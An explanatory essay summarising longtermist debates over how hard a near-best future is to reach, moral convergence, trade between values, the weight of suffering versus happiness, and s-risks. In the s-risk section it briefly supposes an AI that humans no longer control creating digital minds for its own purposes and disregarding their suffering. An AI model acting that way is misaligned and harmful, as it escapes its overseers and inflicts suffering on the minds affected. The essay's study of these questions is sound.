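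## How hard is it to reach a future close to the best possible?

A civilisation could survive, avoid tyranny and protect its values from competition, yet achieve only a small part of what it could have. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this is what usually happens unless people work out what would be best and deliberately aim for it. They compare a near-best future to an island that an expedition hopes to reach. The crew might get there because the island is big, because they navigate well, or because they send out several boats and only one has to arrive. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the island is small, meaning that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best.

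They call a moral view "fussy" if it implies that mostly-great futures are very unlikely, perhaps less than 1% likely, if humanity survives but people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes. On an "easygoing" view, such futures are more likely. Someone with a fussy view can still be an optimist, because people often hit narrow targets on purpose. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them.

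### What a happy world could be missing

Most people would consider the common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion free and happy people live in peace, close to ideal. If what matters is that people can live as they choose, wealth and freedom might be enough for a mostly-great future. But Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that societies often make enormous moral mistakes without noticing. Since farming began, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjection of women or brutal punishments, and even the victims often didn't realise these were wrong. Many moral views imply that people are making very serious mistakes today too, although a religious conservative and a socialist would disagree about what those mistakes are.

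Some mistakes could last even if everyone were rich and content. The most obvious is never spreading beyond our solar system. About 20 billion galaxies are within humanity's reach, but the common-sense utopia needs only one solar system. If additional happy lives make the world better, a civilisation that never spreads loses nearly all the value it could have created, though its citizens may not notice the loss.

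A large civilisation could still have the wrong kind of population. Suppose it has the resources for either 1,000 lives with a wellbeing of 2 each or 100 lives with a wellbeing of 10 each. The total view adds up everyone's wellbeing, so the larger population is better, by 2,000 to 1,000. A critical-level view adds up how far each life is above or below a certain level. If that level is 3, the larger population scores −1,000 and the smaller one +700, so on this view the larger population is worse than having no people at all. According to *how hard to achieve is eutopia*, a summary of the paper, no theory of population ethics can satisfy every one of a set of principles that seem obvious.

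There may be no safe choice about digital minds either. If people own them like software, digital minds might be far worse off than they could be. If they can vote and they multiply quickly, they will soon outvote humans, which would be a disaster on views that give special importance to human values.

People could also misunderstand what makes a life go well. Hedonists think only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter, while others think knowledge and friendship are good in themselves. The two sides rarely disagree about how to help people now, because health, education and money usually bring both kinds of benefit. But a very advanced civilisation could create minds that felt constant bliss and had no knowledge or friends. Hedonists might consider that world close to the best possible, and the other side almost worthless.

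These examples show that each future would be a great loss on some moral view, but not that all of them would be great losses on the same view. A hedonist, for instance, has no reason to worry about blissful minds without friends. The target is narrow only if, on a single view, a future must meet many conditions and failing to meet one of them would make it much worse.

### When one flaw spoils the rest

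Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. If each of five factors reaches 70% of its best level, the future achieves only 0.7^5, or about 17%, of the best possible value. If value were instead the average of the factors, it would be 70%. For the product to reach 50%, each factor would have to reach about 87%. A future with four perfect factors and one at 10% would achieve only 10% of the best possible value.

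Individual lives sometimes seem to work like this. A person with good friends, satisfying work and plenty of money may still have a poor quality of life because of severe depression or constant pain.

In a simple version of the model, each of the five factors is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, regardless of the others' values. The average future then scores about 0.03, and three-quarters of futures score below 0.034. The best feasible future, at the 99.99th percentile, scores about 0.64. A mostly-great future must score at least half of that, and only about 0.6% of futures do.

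The result depends heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. If all five always had the same level, the average would rise to about 0.17, and about 13% of futures would be mostly-great. Real factors are probably partly correlated, since a wise and well-governed society would tend to get many things right together. Some factors might also compensate for others. For example, extra happiness might make up for less variety. The model gives a good reason to think that one failure could greatly reduce a future's value, but weaker evidence that only 0.6% of futures would be mostly-great.

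### Unbounded moral views

Moral views also differ on how much a civilisation with enormous resources must achieve to come close to the best possible future. On an unbounded view, there is no limit to how good the world could be. Total utilitarianism, the standard example, counts each additional happy life as much as the last. By this standard, an ideal civilisation that filled the Milky Way and left the other 20 billion galaxies empty would achieve about one 20-billionth of what it could have.

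Even a civilisation that settled all the galaxies would fall short of a near-best future if it used them badly. Some experiences may be far better than others that take the same resources. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey that Moorhouse and MacAskill cite, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Future minds might be capable of much better experiences than any human, and a civilisation that never created such minds would then miss most of the available value.

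The evidence is mixed on whether the best possible experiences would be far better than the best ones people have now. *Beyond Existential Risk* notes that people's sense of brightness, loudness and weight rises much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and the same may be true of pleasure. It also describes a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of your life and three days of the best possible experience followed by nearly ten years of neutral existence. The second option would be better if the best possible experience were more than about 1,000 times as good as your best moments so far, but few people would find it obviously better. However, humans did not evolve to be as happy as possible, so we may be bad at imagining what other minds could feel.

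Total utilitarianism is fussy even without extreme experiences, because it requires a civilisation to use most of the resources it can reach.

### Bounded moral views

On a bounded view, the value of the world can approach a limit but never pass it. For example, suppose the value of the world is x/(x + 1), where x is the amount of good in it, measured in common-sense utopias. One common-sense utopia is then worth 0.5 and ten are worth 0.91. The limit is 1, so even a million would add little more. This fits the intuition that a happy and free society is already close to the best.

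But this view may become demanding if aliens exist. If they have already created a million common-sense utopias elsewhere, the value of the universe is already very close to the limit of 1. Humanity can then add only a little more value, and creating ten utopias would add almost exactly ten times as much as creating one. The view would therefore rank humanity's options much as total utilitarianism does. To avoid this, someone could apply the limit only to the difference humanity makes.

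Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that such a view can still be fussy, depending on how it treats bad things. Suppose it assigns separate values to the good and the bad and then adds them. Suppose also that humanity settles 10^22 star systems and fills all but one with happy people, while the last contains as much bad as a common-sense utopia contains good. The good is worth almost 1 and the bad is worth −0.5, so the total is only about 0.5. With ten bad star systems, the total falls to 0.09. Ten star systems out of 10^22 are a smaller share than one cent is of all the world's wealth.

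The view becomes easygoing if it subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit, because ten bad systems among 10^22 then hardly matter. But this also has strange results. If a million galaxies of misery exactly cancelled the good in many others, adding a common-sense utopia around one star would raise the value of the whole future from 0 to 0.5. If there is also no limit on how bad the world can be, even a tiny chance of vast suffering could make human extinction preferable.

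Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that only a small and implausible group of views is easygoing. Their objections are serious, but unbounded views also have implausible results. Under total utilitarianism, for example, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. And even if few of the possible views are easygoing, most people could still hold one of them. Someone who mostly wants their family and friends to live well and the future not to be terrible might be satisfied quite easily. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention this view but suspect that few of their readers hold it.

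They also offer a reason to distrust the feeling that utopia is close. People often expect one improvement, such as a better job, to make their lives nearly perfect, and then get used to it and want something else. They may do the same when they imagine an ideal society. This could explain why people would feel that utopia is close even if it isn't, but it doesn't show that the feeling is wrong.

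Someone unsure which view is right might average the scores each view gives. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of a person who divides their confidence equally among three views: an unbounded view, on which the common-sense utopia scores 0.01 out of 100, and two bounded views, on which it scores 80. The average is about 53, just enough to count as mostly-great. But this method assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on every view. They think the gap should generally count for more on the unbounded view, which would lower the average, but admit that philosophers have no agreed way to compare its importance across views.

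### Would better reasoning bring people together?

A narrow target would matter less if everyone eventually learned what it was. One reader of *how hard to achieve is eutopia* asks why anyone needs the answers now, since well-meaning people who control advanced AI could work them out later. Forethought examines this hope in *Convergence and Compromise*. Moral convergence would lead to a great future only if most people with power came to an accurate view of what is good and wanted to act on it.

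Wanting to do something good differs from wanting to do whatever is best. A person who wants to reduce poverty may be right that this is the best thing to do, but they may carry on even if they later learn that another problem matters more. Someone who wants to do whatever is best would switch. Forethought thinks few people today are especially interested in finding out what is best.

Today's moral agreement may not last as people reflect further. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk ten metres are still close together, but after 100 miles they could be very far apart. If moral reflection works like a random walk, the average distance between two people's views grows with the square root of the time they spend reflecting, so a hundred times as much reflection would leave their views ten times as far apart on average.

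AI advisers could correct factual mistakes and faulty logic, and so settle many disputes. Two people who disagree about euthanasia, for example, may disagree only about what would happen if it were legal. But AI advisers may not change what people care about. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, not whether it is wrong. Future people might tell their AI systems to reflect only within the limits of their religion, or to put humans first whatever the arguments against doing so.

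People may also reject conclusions that their wiser selves would accept. Forethought gives the example of buying a birthday present for your partner. Most people would buy one even if they suspected that, after thousands of years of moral reflection, they would see no reason to put their partner's interests above a stranger's.

### The case for moral convergence

Moral realists, who think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, can object that a random walk is the wrong comparison because it assumes that nothing pulls people towards the truth. Mathematicians from very different cultures accept the same proofs, and better reasoning brings them closer together. If morality is similar, people with different starting points could reach the same conclusions. Forethought reports that a surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay expected even a global dictator to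 discover what is valuable and pursue it. *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes a similar hope from Bostrom, that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best path.

Forethought accepts that moral realism makes agreement in belief more likely, but thinks people might still not act on what they learned. The moral truth could be very different from what people want, and a dictator might learn it and not care. If believing a moral truth automatically motivates people, he might avoid learning it, much as some people avoid hearing about their duty to give to charity. This reply shows that convergence could fail, but not that it probably would. A dictator who avoids moral arguments must already suspect what they would show, and many people are more curious than he is.

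Convergence is harder to defend if moral realism is false. A person can then hope, at best, that others will come to share the values he or she would hold after ideal reflection. But people have different starting values and would choose different ways to reflect. Even two people who both became utilitarians might disagree about which experiences are most pleasant and what kinds of mind could have them. On a fussy view, that disagreement alone might lead each to see the other's ideal future as mostly wasted.

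Forethought therefore doubts the common belief that humans would eventually agree with each other but not with aliens or AI systems. Human nature seems too vague to lead everyone to the same precise goal. If something about morality itself, such as the strength of the arguments, could lead everyone there, it would probably influence other intelligent minds too.

### Would wealth make people generous?

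People might devote more of their resources to doing good once they had everything else they wanted. Suppose someone's satisfaction from spending x on themselves is 100 × ln(x), and each unit they give to a good cause adds 1. They will spend the first 100 units on themselves and give away the rest, because after that point giving adds more satisfaction than spending on themselves. With 100 units they give nothing, with 1,000 they give 90%, and with a million they give 99.99%. AI could make people so rich that most of the world's resources would go to good causes even if people were only weakly generous.

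Billionaires' giving offers little reason to hope that people with great wealth will use it for good. Forethought estimates that billionaires hold about $16 trillion and could earn about $800 billion a year from it, but give away only around $50 billion, or 6% of that income. Rich people can also have selfish wishes that never run out, such as collecting galaxies, building endless shrines to themselves, or owning more than their rivals. Those who spend their wealth on a cause may choose the wrong one.

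People are also unlikely to reach a near-best future by accident while pursuing their own interests. Billions of people trying to get richer made the whole world richer, because trade usually leaves both sides better off. But people have little selfish reason to create happy strangers or to treat digital servants well. Future civilisations will probably value knowledge because it is useful, and it may also be good in itself. But if they value it only for its uses, they will probably pursue less of it than if they valued it for its own sake.

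### Trade between moral views

Even if people never agree, they may be able to give each other most of what they want. Suppose there are two equally powerful groups. The first gets 90% of its possible value from the Milky Way and 10% from other galaxies, while the second gets the reverse. If they split every galaxy equally, each achieves 50% of the best outcome by its own standards. If the first takes the Milky Way and the second takes all the other galaxies, each achieves 90%.

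The gains could be larger still. Forethought imagines that most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could have the entire Milky Way, and the utilitarians would give up only about one 20-billionth of the galaxies. Both groups would then have almost everything they wanted. Groups could also share the same resources. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might agree to create minds that are both blissful and wise.

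Forethought considers trade of this kind the most likely route to a mostly-great future. AI could help by finding and enforcing good bargains. The minority would not have to persuade anyone, and could be quite small if it wanted things others hardly cared about.

Trade helps much less if several groups want the same resources for different purposes. Two groups that each want to fill every galaxy with temples to their own god have little to offer each other. Either might find it easier to bargain with environmentalists who want to protect a few beautiful planets. Supporters of a fussy unbounded view are likely to have the same problem, because they need nearly all resources for one particular use. If nobody else wants distant galaxies, they can get them for little in return, but many other people might want them too if they become enormously wealthy.

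Forethought roughly guesses that people with the right altruistic values might be about ten times as common among those who want ever more resources as in the whole population. If one person in 1,000 has those values, they would make up about 1% of that group. If resources were divided equally within the group and no further trade was possible, about 1% would go to the best uses. On an unbounded view, the future might then be worth about 1% of the best feasible one.

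### How threats could undo the gains

People who can bargain can also threaten each other. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her some of his resources. Bob loses whether he gives in or refuses, and from his point of view the world would be better without Alice. Generous people may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose much of what they own even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

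Suppose people use 99% of all resources in the best possible way and 1% to carry out the worst possible threats. If bad things count exactly as much as good ones, the future is worth 99 − 1, or 98% of the best. MacAskill's draft estimate is that bad things should count four to ten times as much. If they count ten times as much, the future is worth 89% of the best, and if they count 100 times as much, it is worth −1%, so extinction would be slightly better.

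Most bounded views are sensitive to such threats, either because they give bad things much more weight than good things or because they calculate good and bad separately. Forethought concludes that if people could reliably prevent threats, trade would probably be enough to reach a mostly-great future on bounded views, but usually not on unbounded ones.

Laws already forbid many kinds of blackmail, but threats are hard to define precisely. Refusing someone a favour, for example, is normally legal even if it upsets them. Groups with different values might not all accept a rule that prevented every harmful threat. Forethought says that it has not studied the problem closely, and that researchers are reluctant to publish on it because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. Its conclusions about trade therefore depend on one of the least understood parts of the argument.

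### What else could prevent a good bargain?

Trade needs at least one person with both the right values and something to offer, so it is less promising when only a few people hold power. If one person in 1,000 has the right values and ten people chosen at random control the world, there is about a 1% chance that any of them has those values. With 1,000 people in control, the chance is about 63%.

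Majorities could also ban things that minorities value highly. Forethought compares this to bans on psychedelic drugs, which may do little harm to society. A future majority might forbid some of the best experiences because they seem unnatural. People might also vote to show loyalty to their side instead of thinking about what would be best.

An early bargain could be better than a later one. People with modest wealth might gladly give up their claim to distant galaxies in return for long and comfortable lives. Once they have those lives, they may want the galaxies as well, and altruists would have little left to offer. But people who bargain early would have had less time to reflect on what they want.

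### MacAskill's estimates

Forethought reports that when MacAskill wrote *What We Owe the Future* in 2022, he thought the expected value of the future, if humanity survived, was less than 1% of what it could be. Some of the arguments about convergence and trade raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and closer study then lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%.

An expected value of 10% could mean a guaranteed future worth 10% of the best feasible one, or a one-in-ten chance of the best feasible future and no value otherwise. But it limits how likely a mostly-great future can be. If no surviving future is worse than extinction, a 10% average allows at most a 20% chance of a future worth 50% or more, and a 5% average allows at most a 10% chance. If some futures are worse than extinction, the same average allows a somewhat higher chance of great ones. MacAskill's estimate rose about tenfold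 because of new arguments, not new data, so other arguments could change it just as much.

### Does it make sense to score futures against an ideal?

Some critics might reject the percentages altogether. They might think that a peaceful farming civilisation and a galaxy of digital minds are too different to compare. They could agree that both are good and that some futures are terrible without believing that either achieves a percentage of an ideal, such as 10% or 60%. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't consider this view unreasonable, but their conclusions don't apply to it.

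A future's score can also change because of facts that make no difference to anyone living in it. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was vastly larger than most had believed. On an unbounded view, this meant that the best feasible future was far better than previously thought. The common-sense utopia would therefore achieve a much smaller share of the best feasible value, even though the people in that utopia would be just as happy. Someone who cares about missed opportunities can accept this, because there was more to gain. But a low score doesn't mean that the lives in a future are bad.

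### Near-worthless or near-best?

If only a narrow range of futures is close to the best, the rest might all seem almost worthless. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers three possible reasons why futures might divide so sharply into near-best and almost worthless. Good civilisations might all converge on the best path, while the others decline. A low limit on value might put nearly every surviving civilisation close to that limit. Or the best use of resources might be over 1,000 times as good as the average of the other worthwhile uses people are likely to choose, so a civilisation would achieve almost nothing unless it chose the best.

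The paper finds the first two reasons unconvincing, on much the same grounds as Moorhouse and MacAskill, and leaves the third open. But even if the best use of resources is 1,000 times better than others, different groups may control different parts of space. If people who choose the best use control 30% of all resources and everyone else produces almost no value by comparison, the future is worth about 30% of the best possible one. With different shares, it could be worth almost any other percentage.

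*Beyond Existential Risk* adds that uncertainty about how value is distributed across futures usually leaves a substantial chance of a future with intermediate value. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that all futures are worth either 0 or 100, and a 50% chance that they are spread evenly between those values. That person should give a 40% chance to a future worth between 10 and 90. The argument can fail if the best futures would be far better in the 0-or-100 case than in the evenly spread case, but the paper finds no reliable way to compare value between the two.

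Many futures could therefore be much better than the present but still much worse than the best feasible one. Suppose that a future in which the world stayed as it is today would be worth 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 100, and that humanity instead reaches a future worth 10. That future would be 100 times as good as one in which the world stayed the same, but it would fall 90 points short of the best feasible future, which is almost as large a loss as the 100 points lost through extinction.

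## How much of the disagreement is about values?

Two people can agree on the probability of every possible future and still disagree about whether humanity's survival is good news. In the invented distribution with an expected value of 14.6, strongly negative futures have a 2% chance and a value of −50, so they lower the expected value by only one point. If someone accepts all the probabilities but thinks those futures are w times as bad, the expected value becomes 15.6 − w. At the weights of four to ten that MacAskill suggests for bad things, it is between 11.6 and 5.6. At a weight of 20, it is −4.4, so extinction would be better than the average future.

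This calculation favors optimists, because good futures contain suffering too. Suppose the mediocre future, worth 5, contains 8 points of good and 3 of bad, and the mostly-great future, worth 70, contains 71 of good and 1 of bad. If good and bad count equally, the expected value is still 14.6. But if the weight applies to everything bad, the expected value falls to zero at a weight of about 5.9, which is within MacAskill's range. Most of the bad now comes from mediocre futures, because they are much more likely than strongly negative ones.

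### Counting happiness and suffering equally

Total utilitarianism usually gives a unit of happiness the same weight as a unit of suffering. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, explains why extinction seems so bad on this view. If the future could contain vast numbers of good lives, the deaths of everyone now alive would be only a small part of the loss.

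Critics object that total utilitarianism can justify almost anything if the numbers are large enough. In one world, 10 billion people have wonderful lives, each worth 100. In another, 20 billion people live in torment, with lives worth −100 each, while 4 trillion others have lives barely worth living, each worth 1. The first world's total is 1 trillion and the second's is 2 trillion, so total utilitarianism ranks the second higher. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius called this kind of result the "very repugnant conclusion".

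Defenders can reply that every theory of population ethics has some implication that seems unacceptable. Mogensen also describes a version of the total view that Teruji Thomas and Jacob Nebel have recently revived. It gives each life two scores, one for higher goods such as autonomy and creativity and one for simpler pleasures. The scores for higher goods determine which world is better, and the scores for simpler pleasures only break ties. On this view, no number of people with only simple pleasures could outweigh the 10 billion wonderful lives.

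However, this version can also make suffering easier to outweigh. American farms produced nearly 9 billion broiler chickens in 2007, and many people believe these birds have lives not worth living. If their misery affects only the lower score, the best human lives could outweigh the misery of any number of chickens. Giving some values absolute priority therefore supports pessimism only if avoiding suffering is one of those values.

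### Giving suffering more weight

Many people feel that the worst pain they can imagine is worse than the greatest pleasure is good. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, warns that this intuition may be a misleading product of evolution. A deadly injury costs an animal all its future offspring, while mating once gains it much less, so natural selection may have made its pains stronger than its pleasures. Artificial minds would not have to be designed with this asymmetry. Shulman imagines "hedonium" and "dolorium", computing hardware that produces as much pleasure or as much pain as possible per unit of energy, and expects the two to be equally efficient by symmetry. If they are, even weak benevolence might make the future good by traditional utilitarian standards, because people would only have to make moderately more hedonium than dolorium.

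One reader objected that far more physical states kill an organism than keep it healthy, so painful states of mind might also be easier to produce than pleasant ones. Shulman replied that evolution linked pain to damage because the link helped animals survive, and that artificial minds need not have the same link.

Knutsson (2017) makes the more basic objection that nobody has defined a unit of pleasure or pain. He compares Shulman's question to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, which has no answer until someone explains how much pride equals a given amount of fear. One proposed unit is the smallest difference a person can notice, but it is unclear how this would work for a fish, let alone a computer. Knutsson adds that equal totals would not imply equal intensity. Hardware that produced the most pleasure overall might produce many mild pleasures, while the worst pain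 could still be far more intense than any pleasure. Hardware designed to produce pain (dolorium) might also take fewer resources to build.

The philosopher Magnus Vinding questions whether any pleasure could match the worst suffering. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection*, he considers the view that people mainly seek to satisfy bothersome needs and desires, in which case there might be nothing better than perfect contentment. Someone who was content and then fell in love may find this hard to believe.

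Shulman gives a good reason not to assume that designed minds would share the limits of animal pleasure. But he accepts that the amount of pain and its moral importance are separate questions. Two people could agree that hedonium and dolorium are equally efficient, and one could still give pain ten times the weight.

People who are unsure about the right weight might average the possibilities. Someone divided equally between weights of 1 and 10 would use 5.5. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Ord point out that some plausible views treat relieving suffering as more important than promoting happiness, but no reasonable view treats it as less important. Anyone who takes these views seriously and averages will therefore give suffering a weight above 1.

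### Suffering that nothing can outweigh

Some pessimists think no finite weight is enough for the worst suffering. In *Pessimism about the future*, Crisp argues that pessimism is no less reasonable than optimism, because agonising torture may be so bad that no amount of good can compensate for it. If it is that bad, a 2% chance of a future full of torture outweighs all the good in the other 98%, and even a mostly great future would be worse than an empty universe if it contained one case of such torture.

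*Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* tests this idea by asking whether people would accept the worst conceivable torture in return for as much happiness as they liked, for as long as they liked. Many would probably refuse. But some of them might still think that a perfectly rational and self-interested person would accept. If so, their refusal may come from fear rather than a considered judgement about value.

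A common objection is the "spectrum" problem, which Crisp discusses. One person suffering agonising torture seems less bad than a thousand people suffering very slightly milder torture, which seems less bad than a million people suffering something slightly milder still. After enough steps, an enormous number of mild headaches would have to be worse than the original torture. That is hard to accept, but so is the alternative, that at some step a tiny reduction in intensity makes an unlimited difference to value.

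MacAskill objects that if preventing one life of extreme suffering matters more than creating any number of happy lives, then preventing a one-in-a-trillion-trillion-trillion chance of such a life seems to matter more too. Vinding replies that this mixes a question about value with a separate puzzle about tiny probabilities. He prefers to compare certain outcomes, and thinks preventing a lifetime of unrelieved torture is better than creating a vast number of blissful lives. Optimists face the same puzzle when they give great weight to a tiny chance of an enormous, happy future.

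Crisp concludes that such pessimists may still agree with optimists that humanity should protect sentient life on Earth, but for quite different reasons.

### Is it good to create happy people?

Other people doubt that additional happy lives make the world better. They think it is bad to create a miserable person but neutral to create a happy one, a view philosophers call the procreation asymmetry. The philosopher Nils Holtug argued that this view favours extinction, because if humanity continues, at least a few future people will be miserable, and on this view the happiness of everyone else cannot make up for their misery.

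Mogensen shows that Holtug's conclusion doesn't follow. In these three worlds, the numbers stand for lifetime wellbeing, and a dash means that the person never exists:

| World | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | – | – |
| B | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 5 | −1 | 5 |

World B adds two lives worth living to world A, so the asymmetry implies that A is not better than B. World C has the same people as B and seems better, because Csaba gains more than Beom-seok loses. If A were better than C, it would also be better than B, so A can't be better than C. But C only adds one miserable life and one happy life to A, so adding a happy life, which the asymmetry treats as neutral, can evidently cancel out the badness of adding a miserable one.

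But a neutral addition can cancel out good things too. Suppose Afryea's wellbeing rises from 5 to 6, which is an improvement, and Beom-seok comes into existence with a life worth 1, which is neutral. It would be better than this outcome if both had 5, and that would be no better than a world where Afryea has 5 and Beom-seok never exists. So the two changes together can't be an improvement.

This makes it harder to defend survival on other grounds. Fanciullo, in *Why prevent human extinction?*, describes recent arguments that humanity's existence has value beyond the welfare of future people. If the procreation asymmetry is right, the neutral lives that come with survival might cancel out this value as well, so survival could be neither better nor worse than extinction.

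The philosopher David Benatar goes further and argues that coming into existence is always a harm. He thinks the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to benefit, while the absence of pleasure is not bad unless somebody is deprived of it. Mogensen replies by comparing two lives, each with two periods. The first has mild pleasure worth 1 in both periods and no pain, and Benatar accepts that such a life is no worse than never existing. The second has great pleasure worth 5 and then mild suffering worth −1. It seems better than the first, so it can't be worse than never existing.

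On all of these views, extinction would harm people already alive. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out that extinction at the time of its publication would have meant 7.6 billion premature deaths. Someone who sees no value in creating happy people can have a strong reason to prevent extinction this century, but has much less reason to care whether humanity lasts for a million years or a billion.

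### How suffering could reach a vast scale

How much weight people give to suffering would matter most if the future contained far more suffering than the past. Such an outcome, known as an s-risk, could come about by accident, through indifference or on purpose.

Accidental suffering might occur because people are mistaken about which things can feel. Researchers could run billions of simulated minds in experiments without realising that they were conscious. People might also know that they were causing suffering but not care enough to stop. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, describe "sentient tools", such as robots that do the work of a civilisation or insects that people use to help make other planets habitable. An AI that humans no longer controlled might create digital minds for its own purposes and care just as little about their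 suffering.

Anthis lists revenge, justice, religion, sadism and threats against rivals among the possible reasons for deliberate harm. Few people pursue suffering for its own sake, but a few could cause a great deal of it if they had dolorium, hardware designed to produce suffering. If dolorium produced 1,000 times as much suffering as unhappy digital workers running on the same resources, a group that used 0.1% of all resources for it would cause about as much suffering as everyone else would by using the other 99.9% for unhappy workers.

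Indifference and intent are hard to separate in practice. Anthis notes that factory farming can support both sides of the argument about human intentions, because the suffering is a by-product, but humanity chooses not to end it.

Whether humanity's survival looks good or bad can depend on how much animals count. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that wild vertebrates outnumber humans by 10,000 to one, and that insects and spiders do so by at least 100 million to one. They modelled a future in which a civilisation like ours spreads through space. That future had positive expected value if each animal counted in proportion to its number of neurons, but negative expected value if it counted in proportion to the square root of that number. A human has about 86 billion neurons, so an insect with 100,000 would count for about one 860,000th of a human on the first measure and about one 930th on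 the second.

The effect of humans on wild animals is just as hard to judge. Mogensen cites research showing that populations of land vertebrate species shrank by 28% on average over about forty years. On the total view, this decline counts against humanity if most wild animals have lives worth living, and in our favour if their lives are mostly bad. On a critical-level view, it may count in our favour even if their lives are slightly good, as long as they fall below the critical level.

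The same reasoning could apply to digital minds. Hanson imagines an economy of minds copied from human brains, in which many copies exist for only minutes or hours to do a single task. Their short lives might be pleasant and still fall below a critical level. It is also unclear whether digital workers would need to feel pain. Reducing Suffering's *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* considers whether engineers could motivate them with "gradients of bliss", so that mistakes made them less happy but never miserable. The essay reaches no firm answer, and it expresses doubt that our robot descendants would be altruistic enough to do this even if it were possible.

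### Does preventing extinction make the future better?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that future people will probably devote more resources to creating what we would value after careful reflection than to creating what we would condemn. They reason that future people's preferences might match the ones we would have after such reflection, be unrelated to them or be their exact opposite. They think exact opposites are unlikely because there are so many other things people could want.

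Even if people spend more on creating good than on creating bad, the side effects of everything else they do could outweigh the difference. Suppose future people spend 5% of their resources on creating good, 0.5% on creating bad and the rest on unrelated goals. If each 1% spent on good adds one point of value and each 1% spent on bad removes one, the intended effects total 4.5 points. The other 94.5% would cancel this out if every 1% caused about 0.05 points of harm. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that side effects could be devastating, but think a little concern for sentient tools could greatly reduce the harm. They also expect altruists to create minds designed for bliss, which would produce far more happiness per unit of resources than ordinary activity.

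Anthony DiGiovanni's 2021 critique is partly moral. He thinks the very repugnant conclusion is a strong reason to doubt the view that happiness can always outweigh suffering, and that many people who care about the long-run future have neglected the alternatives to it. But he also argues that people who weigh happiness and suffering equally should be less optimistic.

One of his reasons is that good may be more complicated than bad. The philosopher Thomas Hurka imagined one world containing only mindless pleasure and another containing only intense physical pain. He thought the first would be good but not very good, while the second would be terrible. Great value may require many things at once, as Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest, while severe suffering requires none of them. If so, even well-meaning people may often fail to achieve great value. DiGiovanni sees a tension between the belief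 that value is complex and the hope that good intentions will usually produce it. His point is weaker against people who think happiness alone is enough for great value.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that pessimists also have a reason to favor human settlement of space. If aliens or another species from Earth settled it instead, their values would probably be further from ours. DiGiovanni replies that someone who expects human settlement to be bad should welcome it for this reason only if the alternative is sufficiently worse. If there is a 20% chance that others would replace us, their settlement would have to be more than five times as bad as ours. A new species on Earth would also need millions of years to develop, so it would reach fewer galaxies.

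Humans might also relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere in the universe. In a rough calculation, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that future people will spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on opposite ones. DiGiovanni thinks the ratio should be ten at most, because people who want to spread life may increase suffering while believing they are helping. With that change alone, humanity would be expected to cause more suffering than it relieved. Neither ratio rests on data, so the calculation mainly shows how easily the answer can change.

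Both sides agree that it is not enough to say that later generations can decide whether to settle space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that the worst futures probably have indifferent or malicious rulers, who would not stop for moral reasons. When they assumed a 90% chance that the future's value lies between −0.9 and 0.9, the option of stopping was worth only 0.07. Anthis adds that the argument is circular because it assumes humanity will use its options well, which is what pessimists doubt.

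Their recommendations differ less than their forecasts. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think efforts to prevent extinction often also reduce the risk of smaller catastrophes and encourage international cooperation. They estimate that preventing those smaller catastrophes does about half as much long-term good as preventing extinction. But they accept that efforts to prevent extinction may look "somewhat unexciting or neutral" to the most sceptical pessimists. DiGiovanni would rather work directly on cooperation and on reducing s-risks. He firmly rejects trying to make extinction more likely, partly because it would betray people with other values and could cause other catastrophes.

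### Pessimism without extra weight on suffering

Different moral views can't explain every pessimist's outlook. Anthis gives happiness and suffering equal weight, and he thinks creating a happy person is as valuable as making an existing person happy. MacAskill, who gives suffering more weight, is more optimistic. Anthis is pessimistic mainly because of what he predicts will happen, for example to the many powerless minds he expects to exist.

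Anthis scored more than twenty arguments about the value of human expansion into space and combined the scores in various ways. The total was highly negative in about 30% of these combinations, weakly negative in 40%, weakly positive in 30% and almost never highly positive. These percentages show how much the result depended on the method and on whose scores he used. They are not probabilities of good and bad futures, and Anthis urges readers to treat all such estimates with great caution.

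His equal weights are also less neutral than they sound. He believes happiness and suffering have no natural units, so he chooses units that give one of each equal moral weight. Someone else could choose a larger unit of suffering and describe the same facts as a difference in moral weight.

### Which disputes could evidence settle?

Evidence could settle some of these disputes, but others would remain even if everyone knew exactly what was going to happen:

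| Dispute | Kind | What might change people's minds |
|---|---|---|
| Would another species settle space if humans died out? | Empirical | Evidence about how often intelligent life evolves |
| Will people care about the welfare of digital minds? | Empirical | How companies and governments treat minds that may be conscious |
| Can designed minds feel pleasure as intense as the worst pain? | Mixed | An agreed way to compare them, followed by experiments |
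| How much does an insect count compared with a human? | Mixed | Research on consciousness and arguments about moral status |
| Do most wild animals have lives worth living? | Mixed | Studies of their experiences and a view of what makes a life good |
| How much happiness makes up for a given amount of suffering? | Moral | Moral argument |
| Can any good outweigh agonising torture? | Moral | Moral argument |
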